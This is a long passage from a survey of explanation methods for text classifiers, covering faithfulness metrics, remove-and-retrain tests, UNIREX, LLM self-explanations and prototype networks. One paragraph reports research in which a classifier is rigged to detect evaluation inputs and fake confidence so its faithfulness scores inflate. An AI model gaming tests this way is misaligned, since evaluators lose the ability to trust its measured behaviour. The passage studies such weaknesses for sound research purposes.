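Human highlights can also disagree with the tests of faithfulness. When researchers applied several highlighting methods to the same classifier of film reviews, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, with a ranking score of 0.417 against 0.280. Random words scored 0.259. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, so the words that people found important were not the ones whose removal affected the classifier most. On e-SNLI, however, LIME did better on both measures.

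High overlap with annotators' highlights doesn't make a highlight faithful, because annotators mark the words that would convince a person of the correct label. If the classifier chose the wrong label, a highlight that matches theirs misrepresents how the classifier made its choice.

A faithful highlight can also have low overlap with human highlights, sometimes only because of how people annotate. In e-SNLI, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second. A model that relied on the first sentence would therefore lose points for highlighting words there. In several other datasets, annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for parts of three test sets.

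### Texts unlike any in training

Both faithfulness scores depend on how the classifier responds to texts with words missing, and its training data may not have included such texts. Its confidence could fall because the evidence was removed or because the input is unlike the texts it was trained on.

An experiment on images shows how large the second effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform color. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed for the labels remained.

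In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that this alone doesn't invalidate the scores. If deleting words changes a particular model's output, the deletion caused the change, however odd the resulting text. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a blank marker produces an input that never appeared in training, so the classifier's output for it, and therefore every word's importance score, depends on accidents such as the random numbers training started with.

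They also compared five ways of removing words, such as cutting them out, replacing them with a marker and setting their embeddings to zero. Even with the same words removed, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the marker. Two researchers could therefore get different scores for the same highlights on the same classifier if they removed the words differently.

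*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that the errors can be biased toward one class. A classifier correctly found a tumor in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out and the tumor was left visible.

### Retraining on what remains

Hooker and colleagues propose a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the supposedly important parts from every training and test example, trains a new classifier, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained after random removals. The incomplete test inputs therefore resemble the data the new classifier was trained on.

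However, the test now measures whether the removed parts contained information that a new classifier needs, not whether the original one used them. These can differ when several words in a text carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the original classifier relies on "great" and the highlight correctly marks it. After retraining without that word, the new classifier can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful highlight seems unfaithful.

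Their version removes a tenth of the words, retrains the network, and recalculates which words matter before removing the next tenth. Once "great" is removed, a faithful method should highlight "liked". They tested four highlighting methods on eight datasets with two kinds of network, and none was consistently the most faithful. The ranking depended on both the task and the network.

Retraining can also give an importance map a better score after it is blurred, even though blurring cannot add any information about the classifier. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that a common kind of blurring improved the ROAR result for image classifiers in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely cause is that blurred maps remove solid patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered dots. When they removed half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy was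 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a single block. They did not test text, but highlights made of whole phrases might gain a similar advantage over scattered words.

### Training with gaps from the start

Hase and colleagues instead prepare the classifier for the test by adding, for every training text, a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on full texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the classifier up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

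Training the classifier on text with gaps also changed the scores. The researchers used a simple search that tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the search's highlights fell from 0.56 for an ordinary classifier to 0.32 for one trained with gaps. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made good scores too easy to find. A classifier trained with gaps may also have learned to use weaker evidence that an ordinary one ignores, in which case removing the strongest words would matter less. The random search found highlights with better sufficiency scores than LIME's in nine of ten comparisons, so getting a good sufficiency score does not take much insight into the classifier.

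Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the idea to texts with any share of their words masked, from none to all. They leave half of each training batch unmasked so that the model still handles ordinary texts. To detect unfamiliar inputs, they add a statistical check that compares the network's internal embeddings for a text masked according to a highlight with those for randomly masked texts. An input that passes this check can still be unfamiliar.

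Unlike retraining, this approach lets the developer test the same classifier that users will get. But the classifier has to be trained for it. A classifier already in use would have to be replaced with one trained this way, and the test results would apply only to the replacement.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs:

corrected scores = W × original scores + b

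They fit W and b so that the corrected label for an incomplete input matches the original label for the complete one. For a classifier with two labels, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The correction can undo a general drift towards "healthy", but it treats all inputs with the same uncorrected scores alike, so it can't fix an odd response to one particular combination of words.

Another option is to remove words only partly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses "soft" versions of both scores, which randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. In the sufficiency test, a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its numbers. Damaged embeddings may disrupt the network less than missing words do, but they don't occur in ordinary texts either.

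### Perfect scores by design

The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the highlight, whether the developer starts from the full text or from the highlight. Its output is the same both times, so

sufficiency = m(r)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ = 0

for every text. This is a property of the design, so even a degenerate model that signals the label through the first or last word gets a perfect score. The score can differ from zero only if the developer passes the highlight through the selector again and it drops some of the words.

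Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) note in *UNIREX* that comprehensiveness has no such guarantee. It can expose the first-or-last-word code. After the developer deletes the first word of a negative review, the selector can still infer the label from the rest and pick the new first word. The output stays the same, so comprehensiveness is close to zero. But a sound highlight would also score low if the review stated its verdict twice, so a low score is only a reason to investigate further.

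### Whether sufficient highlights are useful for training

If a sufficient highlight contains the evidence for a label, pointing it out should help a classifier learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with human highlights from six datasets, divided into 14 tasks, and four small transformers, including BERT. They trained three versions of each model for each task. The first learned only the labels, the second also learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words, and the third learned to find those words.

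They expected models to find sufficient highlights more easily and to benefit more from them, but the results supported neither expectation. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well the models found the highlighted words. Attention training tended to help BERT more on datasets with more sufficient highlights, but with six data points the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Attention training improved average results on only six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The clearest gain came when BERT recognized arguments about unfamiliar topics, where its F1 rose by 14%.

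Across individual texts, the pattern was even reversed. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the highlight alone was least adequate, to the 10% with the lowest. On the task where attention training had helped most, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that the score mainly reflects the influence of the words outside the highlight, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

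Part of this pattern follows from the formula, because Kamp and colleagues used the probability of the correct label rather than the label the model chose. With two labels, a score of 0.6 requires the ordinary model to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction must be right, while a score of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 0.4, so its prediction must be wrong. The negative result for training is therefore better supported than the reversed pattern.

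### Training a model on the measures

Chan and colleagues train directly for good scores. Their framework, UNIREX, minimizes

label error + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × difference from human highlights

The comprehensiveness loss falls as the classifier does worse without the highlighted words, up to a limit, and the sufficiency loss falls as it does better with only those words. Selecting the top-ranked words has no useful gradient, so training on these two losses can't directly change which words the method highlights. In most versions, training changes the classifier instead, so that it learns to rely on the highlighted words.

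The table shows results on sentences from film reviews. Integrated gradients is a post hoc method that adds up the slopes of the output along a path from a blank input to the real one. Accuracy was between 93.0% and 94.1% in every row.

| Training | Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| UNIREX | Random | 0.171 | 0.327 |
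| UNIREX | Marked by people | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| UNIREX | Not marked by people | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| UNIREX | Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| UNIREX | Chosen by a second trained network | 0.319 | 0.167 |

The best version did much better than the ordinary classifier, and this may be a real gain in faithfulness. If training makes the classifier depend on the highlighted words, the highlight does describe how it works. But the random highlights, which explain nothing, also had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients. After such training, the words people had marked scored about the same as those they had left unmarked. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the classifier learning to be less confident whenever words are missing.

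The scores are still somewhat informative, because random highlights did badly on sufficiency, but they don't have the same meaning as an ordinary classifier's scores. The fair baseline for the 0.319 in the last row is the 0.171 that random words reach after the same training, not the untrained method's 0.119.

Chan and colleagues also tested the trained models on hate speech detection, which the models had not been trained on. The last version in the table had a label F1 of 10.4 but a comprehensiveness of 0.167, compared with 0.135 for the ordinary model. They take this as a sign that faithfulness carries over to new tasks. However, a general tendency to lose confidence when words are missing would also carry over, and random highlights reached a comprehensiveness of 0.150.

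Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately inflated a classifier's scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They put a detector in front of the classifier to recognize whether an input is a complete text, a highlight alone or a text without its highlight. The classifier handles complete texts as usual, but the program reports full confidence in the label for a highlight alone and none for a text without its highlight. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65, although the labels and highlights for complete reviews stayed the same. They also show that a model can inflate scores from EVAL-X, the separate classifier trained on random masks.

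A developer can adjust the highlight instead of the classifier. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) keep a trained classifier fixed and search for the mask that makes the highlight sufficient, comprehensive and compact, so the scores still describe the original classifier. But the search can also find masks that score well because the classifier responds oddly to incomplete texts. To make this harder, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise and favor smooth masks.

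### Whether highlights help people

A faithful highlight should help a person predict what the classifier will do. Chan and colleagues tested this with five annotators and 50 sentences from film reviews. The annotators read each sentence with some words highlighted, guessed whether the model had labeled it positive or negative, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In a separate task, they saw the model's label and rated how well the highlight fitted it from 1 to 5.

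| Highlights | Correct guesses | Confidence | Fit with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 3.02 | – |
| Marked by people | 81.2% | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, second trained network | 83.6% | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| UNIREX, integrated gradients | 72.0% | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| A2R with human highlights | 41.2% | 2.83 | 2.97 |

People guessed correctly 8.4 percentage points less often with the best UNIREX highlights than with none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers scored guesses made with no highlights or with human highlights against the correct label instead of a model's output. But the UNIREX model was about 94% accurate, so the difference in scoring could account for only about six of those points if the 50 sentences were typical. The experiment had too few annotators and sentences to establish that highlights do harm, but it offers no sign that they help. Highlights also had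 little room to help, since people can usually tell the sentiment of a film-review sentence by reading it. The experiment doesn't show whether highlights would help people correct the classifier, because the annotators had no chance to do so.

The A2R model in the last row was also trained on human highlights, and its highlights overlapped well with them. But it often predicted the wrong label while its highlights pointed to the right one. The annotators did worse than chance with these highlights, yet were more confident than with any other model's.

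## Highlights requested from a large language model

A general-purpose language model can highlight words without being specially designed to do so. A user gives it a film review, asks whether the review is positive or negative, and then asks which words show this. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used two such prompts. The first offered two lettered answers, and the second asked for a limited number of individual words from the review in a machine-readable format. This method requires no training data, and a developer can adapt the prompts to another task in minutes.

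The model reads the whole review and chooses the label before it writes out the highlighted words. The label therefore can't depend on which words it writes, and nothing in the design ensures that those words are the ones that affected the label. The exclusion guarantee of a select-then-predict model doesn't apply here. The model can also return words that aren't in the review.

Asking for the label and the words in a single prompt may also change the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a request for an explanation may influence the decision itself. The user would then get an explanation of a decision the model would not have made if asked for the label alone.

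Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, show how weakly a model's label can depend on the words it quotes. They asked for a label, quotations from the text and a short written explanation in one response, and changed only the language of the explanation. For pairs of Hindi sentences, masking the words that Qwen2.5-7B had quoted changed its label in 71.9% of cases when the explanation was in Hindi and 46.1% when it was in English, though accuracy was almost the same (81.1% and 80.6%). Yet the quotations given with English explanations agreed slightly better with human highlights. Masking had less effect with English explanations in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Shorter quotations alone wouldn't explain this, because the quoted words by themselves also preserved the label more often with English explanations.

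### Agreement with people

The current version of Brandl and Eberle's paper covers four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models labeled sentences from film reviews, looked for signs of forced labor in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against Wikipedia passages. The table shows how well the models' quotations agreed with human highlights, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement.

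| Task | Average length (tokens) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | 21 | about 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labor: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labor: abusive conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Length explains only part of this. Articles about overtime contain distinctive words such as "hours", while the evidence for abuse of vulnerability consists largely of words such as "workers" that appear throughout the collection. On the climate claims, agreement among the three human annotators was only 0.36, so a score of 0.24 is not as poor as it looks.

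Brandl and Eberle also masked the quoted words and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakened. Over the first 10% of words masked, the model's quotations had at least as much effect as the human highlights, and more than the words chosen by two post hoc methods. But the comparison with the post hoc methods favored the quotations and human highlights, because the researchers first sorted those words by testing which removals had the largest effect, while the post hoc methods used their own rankings. The quoted words had a weaker effect when masked in random order. The researchers requested quotations only when the model's label was correct, so the results don't cover mistakes.

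Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, examined DeepSeek-R1's written explanations, including those for wrong labels. A simple linear classifier chose its own label for each text and identified the words that counted for or against that label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the opposing words when its label was wrong. But if DeepSeek-R1 and the linear classifier chose different labels, words that DeepSeek-R1 cited in favor of its own choice could count as opposing, so the definition may have produced some of the pattern. The linear classifier also can't show which words DeepSeek-R1 used to choose its label.

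### Training a model to name the deciding word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to make quotations more faithful through training. For a text such as "I hate waking up early", they replaced one word at a time with a blank marker and recorded how much the model's probability for its own label ŷ fell:

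influence of word w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

When the training prompt asked for the most important word, the target answer was the word with the largest influence, here "hate". The researchers used the same word to build two other kinds of examples. In one, the model had to return the text with that word blanked out. In the other, it had to replace the word so that the label would change, as in "I love waking up early". They trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions.

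The test was to remove the word that the model named and check whether the model's label changed. The table shows how often it did.

| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| News topic | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

Many texts keep their label whichever word is removed, so the low percentages don't mean that most answers were wrong. With two labels, if there is a word whose removal would change the label, removing the most influential word will change it. In 1,000 of the sentiment examples built for the smaller model, removing the most influential word changed the label only 34.2% of the time, so 30.0% is probably close to the maximum.

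Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after the models were trained to name words, their accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one. A model that has become worse at a task may also change its labels more easily, so the larger model's gain on news topics is hard to interpret.

After learning to name words on the sentiment task, the larger model also improved by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news topics. On sentiment, it got better at blanking out and replacing words, which it had not practiced. Training in blanking out or replacing words didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. Models trained to name one word still did better than untrained models when both could name as many words as they liked, even when the lists compared were the same length.

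A developer can also find the most influential word directly by running the model once with each word removed. The trained model answers in one step, but its answer is a guess at what that procedure would find.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used rewards to train models to write faithful explanations. They inserted a word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or left out one that hadn't. For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3 8B, and the gains extended to new datasets. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other, where the correlation was at most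 0.18. The researchers tested which insertions changed the answer only once, before training, so the rewards may not have matched the model's decisions later in training.

### Editing the text to change the label

A user can also ask the model for a counterfactual self-explanation, in which it edits the text as little as possible to change the label. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model labeled a film review or a pair of sentences from ERASER, edited it, and then labeled the edited version.

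Larger models changed their own labels more often (correlation with size 0.87), and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits inside the passages that people had highlighted (correlation 0.78).

When the researchers prompted the model to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and agreed better with human highlights, but they changed the label less often. Judging the explanations by their resemblance to human ones would therefore have favored the less faithful prompt.

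If an edit changes the label, the replaced words weren't necessarily the reason for the original label. Suppose a model labels "The room was warm and the staff were kind" as positive, and then changes "warm" to "filthy". The label may become negative because "filthy" is such strong evidence, even if "warm" hardly mattered. Deleting "warm" would test its influence better, though the model might respond oddly to the gap.

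A successful edit also doesn't require self-knowledge. Any competent writer can turn a favorable review into an unfavorable one, and most good classifiers would then label it negative. Larger models write and classify better, which could account for much of the trend. A failed edit is also ambiguous, since a small change may not reverse a review with ten separate complaints.

### Importance scores and written reasons

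Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) used this test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare word-importance scores put into sentences with reasons the models wrote themselves. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

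| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Important evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A single word did not help predict the model's answers here, although it might be more informative in sentiment classification, where a word such as "hate" is strong evidence of the sentiment. Reasons written after the answer, which are closest to a requested highlight, helped only slightly. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of the information in it was about the passage, not the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers.

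Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a similar test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models made yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted their judgments on similar cases. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

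(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger models, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own behavior. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

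### Language models and trained selectors

In an appendix to their paper on A2I, Liu and colleagues compare their selectors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave one version of Llama two worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuned another on labels, without human highlights. The selector in the table is FR with the A2I attacker, set to choose about 10% of the words. The scores are F1 for agreement with human highlights.

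| Reviews | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, look | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer, smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotels, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotels, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The selector beat the fine-tuned model on three of the six aspects and lost on the other three. Given only two examples, Llama did very badly on the beer reviews. In one case it justified a label for look by quoting praise for the beer's taste. The scores depend on the length of the highlights, which the researchers set for the selector but not for Llama. When the selector highlighted about 20% of the words, its score for look rose to 82.7.

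These figures measure only plausibility. Liu and colleagues don't report how accurately Llama labeled the reviews, because many of its responses contained no clear label, including 53.0% of the fine-tuned model's responses for hotel cleanliness.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2024, is small and weak by current standards, so its scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do. If the size trend that Kalyvas and colleagues found also holds for quotations, a current large model should agree with people considerably better. Better agreement with human highlights is therefore no longer a strong reason to train a selector.

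The remaining reasons to train a selector are control and lower computation. The developer sets the approximate length of the highlight and knows which words the predictor received. The 2016 model of Lei and colleagues has about 358,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for even this small Llama, so it takes much less computation to label millions of texts. But a trained selector needs labeled data. Liu and colleagues used about 14,500 labeled reviews for hotel location and at least 27,000 for every other beer and hotel aspect. For a new task without such data, prompting a language model is the practical choice, and the developer can test the model's quotations by deleting them from the text and running it again.

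A developer can also train a separate classifier only on evidence quoted by a language model, much as FRESH trains one on text selected using importance scores. The developer would then know exactly which words the classifier received, but the selection of quotations could still reveal the language model's own classification.

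## Classifying a text by its similarity to stored examples

Prototype networks, the alternative to highlights, compute a label from a text's similarity to a small set of learned examples.

### From digits and birds to reviews

The design began with images. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network compresses each 784-pixel image into an embedding of 40 numbers and measures the squared distance from that embedding to each of 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers. A final layer scores each digit with a learned weighted sum of these distances. Another network turns the prototypes into images so that people can look at them. If a 9 is badly written, the closest prototypes should include both 9s and 4s, and the user can see why the label is uncertain.

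Li and colleagues' network labeled 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary image classifier. They contrasted their design with that of Lei et al. and suggested that the two could be used together.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) compares parts of images instead of whole images. Its network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds and has ten prototypes per species, each representing a small patch such as a head or a wing. It divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and keeps the best match in the grid for each prototype. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototypical wing. The network computes a weighted sum of these scores for every species. Switching to prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points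 across six underlying image networks.

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, brought the idea to text and other sequences. In their network, ProSeNet, a recurrent network reads a review and produces one embedding for all of it. The similarity to prototype i is

aᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The weights can't be negative, so resembling a prototype can add to a label's score but never reduce it.

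Ming and colleagues give the example of the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". Its similarity to the prototype "good food but worst service" is 0.69, and that prototype has a weight of 2.1 for the negative label, so it contributes 1.45 to that label's score. The prototype "service is really slow" has a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it contributes 0.33. Like the review, the first prototype moves from praise to complaint, a pattern that highlighting one or two words could not show.

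In 2019, ProSeNet correctly labeled 95.5% of short restaurant reviews as positive or negative, compared with 95.6% for the same kind of recurrent network without prototypes. Both predicted the correct star rating, from one to five, 60.7% of the time.

Ming and colleagues also tested whether people's judgments of similarity match the network's. Participants read a review and three prototypes, one of which was the network's closest match, and chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or rejected all three. Excluding questions where most people rejected all three, the network's match was the most popular choice 61.8% of the time. Individual participants agreed with the most popular choice 66.7% of the time. The network did nearly as well, even though participants had the advantage that their own votes helped decide the most popular choice.

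### How Proto-Trex reaches a label

Friedrich and colleagues put a pretrained transformer in place of the recurrent network. Their Proto-Trex networks have ten prototypes, divided equally between the labels, and classify a text in four steps:

1. The transformer turns the text into an embedding e.
2. The prototype layer computes the similarity between e and each of the ten prototypes.
3. For each label, a final layer multiplies the similarities by that label's weights and adds up the results.
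4. A softmax function turns the labels' scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The last two steps are

score(c) = Σ w(c, j) × sim(e, pⱼ), summed over the ten prototypes

P(c) = e^score(c) / Σ e^score(c′), summed over all the labels c′

where w(c, j) is the weight of prototype j for label c. If the positive label scores 2.0 and the negative one 0.5, their probabilities are 82% and 18%.

Friedrich and colleagues tried two measures of similarity. One is the distance between the embeddings with a minus sign in front, so that closer prototypes get higher values:

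sim(e, p) = −‖e − p‖

The other is cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions in which the two embeddings point:

sim(e, p) = (e · p) / (‖e‖ × ‖p‖)

The closest prototype can depend on whether the classifier uses the distance formula or cosine similarity. Suppose a text has the embedding (3, 4), and the prototypes are (6, 8) and (4, 3). The distance formula gives −5 for (6, 8) and −1.41 for (4, 3), so (4, 3) is closer. Cosine similarity gives 1 for (6, 8), which points in the same direction as the text, and 0.96 for (4, 3), so (6, 8) is closer. On Yelp reviews, cosine similarity was more accurate with all five transformers that the researchers tested, though always by less than one percentage point. Training with it also converged faster.

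Like Ming and colleagues, Friedrich and colleagues restrict the weights so that a prototype doesn't count against a label. They write the restriction as min(w, 0), which would leave only zeros and negative weights. The weights in their examples are positive, so they probably meant max(w, 0).

### A restaurant review

One of their examples is the review "I really like the good food and kind service here." The table shows the four prototypes that contributed most to its positive label, each shortened to a few words.

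| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay Bay!" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Service was great and food was awesome." | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting and welcoming." | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The prototype at the top is the least similar of the four. Its full text praises "great friends" and "great times" but mentions neither food nor service. It comes first because its weight is much larger than the others'. The most similar prototype, whose full text praises the food and service, comes third.

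A prototype's weight stays the same for every review, so a prototype with a large weight will tend to come first in many explanations. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the prototype about great service and awesome food can contribute at most 3.04. Even if a review repeated that prototype's text exactly, the "hidden gem" prototype would still come first as long as its similarity to the review was above 0.38.

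A user who sees only the top example could easily assume it is the closest match. The similarity and the weight need to appear beside it, because the label depends on their product. The probability of a positive label also depends on the negative label's score. The four contributions add up to 8.77. If that were the whole positive score, the probability would be over 99% with a negative score of 2, but only 68% with a negative score of 8.

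### Comparing a few words at a time

The restaurant example uses SBERT, a version of BERT that produces one embedding for a whole text. Friedrich and colleagues also used the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions with images, in the same way. With BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), they kept a separate embedding for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and compared combinations of four tokens with prototypes of the same length.

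A text has a great many such combinations. The number of ways to choose k words from l is

l! / (k! × (l − k)!)

There are 91,390 ways to choose four tokens from a text of 40, the longest the researchers kept. They tried two ways to reduce this number. The first is a sliding window that takes only neighboring words, which leaves 37 combinations for a text of 40 tokens. The window can also skip words at regular intervals to reach more distant ones. The second is an extra attention layer that first selects the most important words, twice as many as the prototype has, up to ten. For a four-token prototype, it selects eight words, which leaves 70 combinations.

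Windows of neighboring words were more accurate than attention on Yelp, by 1.2 points with GPT-2, 1.6 with DistilBERT and 2.4 with BERT, even though attention can combine words from anywhere in the text. The attention layer tended to pick punctuation and very common words such as "the". Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to transformer embeddings, which vary especially strongly with the surrounding text for such words.

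The embedding of a full stop may therefore contain useful information about the whole sentence, but the user sees only the full stop. The windows have a milder version of this problem, because the embedding of each word in a window can also reflect words outside the window. The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily display this information.

The word-level version with GPT-2 also ranks a less similar prototype first for the restaurant review. The top prototype contributes 0.43 × 17.13 = 7.37, and the next one contributes 0.56 × 12.14 = 6.80.

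### Accuracy with and without prototypes

Friedrich and colleagues compared each Proto-Trex network with the same transformer followed by two ordinary layers. They tested both on Yelp reviews, film reviews and online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, so guessing would score about 50%. Each cell lists the plain model's score first, then the Proto-Trex score.

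| Transformer | Yelp | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 94.92 → 93.59 | 84.56 → 80.05 | 84.40 → 73.19 |
| CLIP | 93.78 → 87.16 | 75.49 → 63.52 | 80.82 → 67.75 |
| BERT | 89.41 → 92.10 | 61.45 → 75.51 | 76.88 → 79.35 |
| GPT-2 | 93.78 → 95.32 | 87.05 → 84.57 | 81.56 → 84.14 |
| DistilBERT | 92.91 → 92.71 | 79.62 → 78.64 | 81.57 → 83.39 |

Prototypes lowered accuracy in nine of the fifteen comparisons and raised it in six. SBERT and CLIP, which compare whole texts, lost accuracy on every dataset. On film reviews, CLIP lost nearly half of its margin over guessing. Much of this loss came from projection, the step that replaces each learned prototype with a real training example. Without projection, CLIP scored 73.62% on the film reviews.

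The word-level networks did not use projection in this way, and their largest loss was 2.48 points. BERT improved on all three datasets, but its 14-point gain on film reviews reflects more the poor performance of the plain model, which scored 18 points below its smaller version, DistilBERT. The researchers describe optimizing the prototypes and the final layer, so they may have left the transformers unchanged. That would help explain why even the best film-review score, 87.05%, is well below the 93% to 94% that Chan and colleagues' classifiers reached on film-review sentences in 2022.

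### Later text classifiers

A whole review is an imprecise explanation if it praises one thing and criticizes another. *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) therefore introduces ProtoLens, a network that finds a separate passage of the input for each prototype. ProtoLens compares overlapping short stretches of the text with a prototype, estimates the position and width of the best match, and then embeds only that passage. This gives every prototype its own highlight, which is close to the combination that Li and colleagues had suggested.

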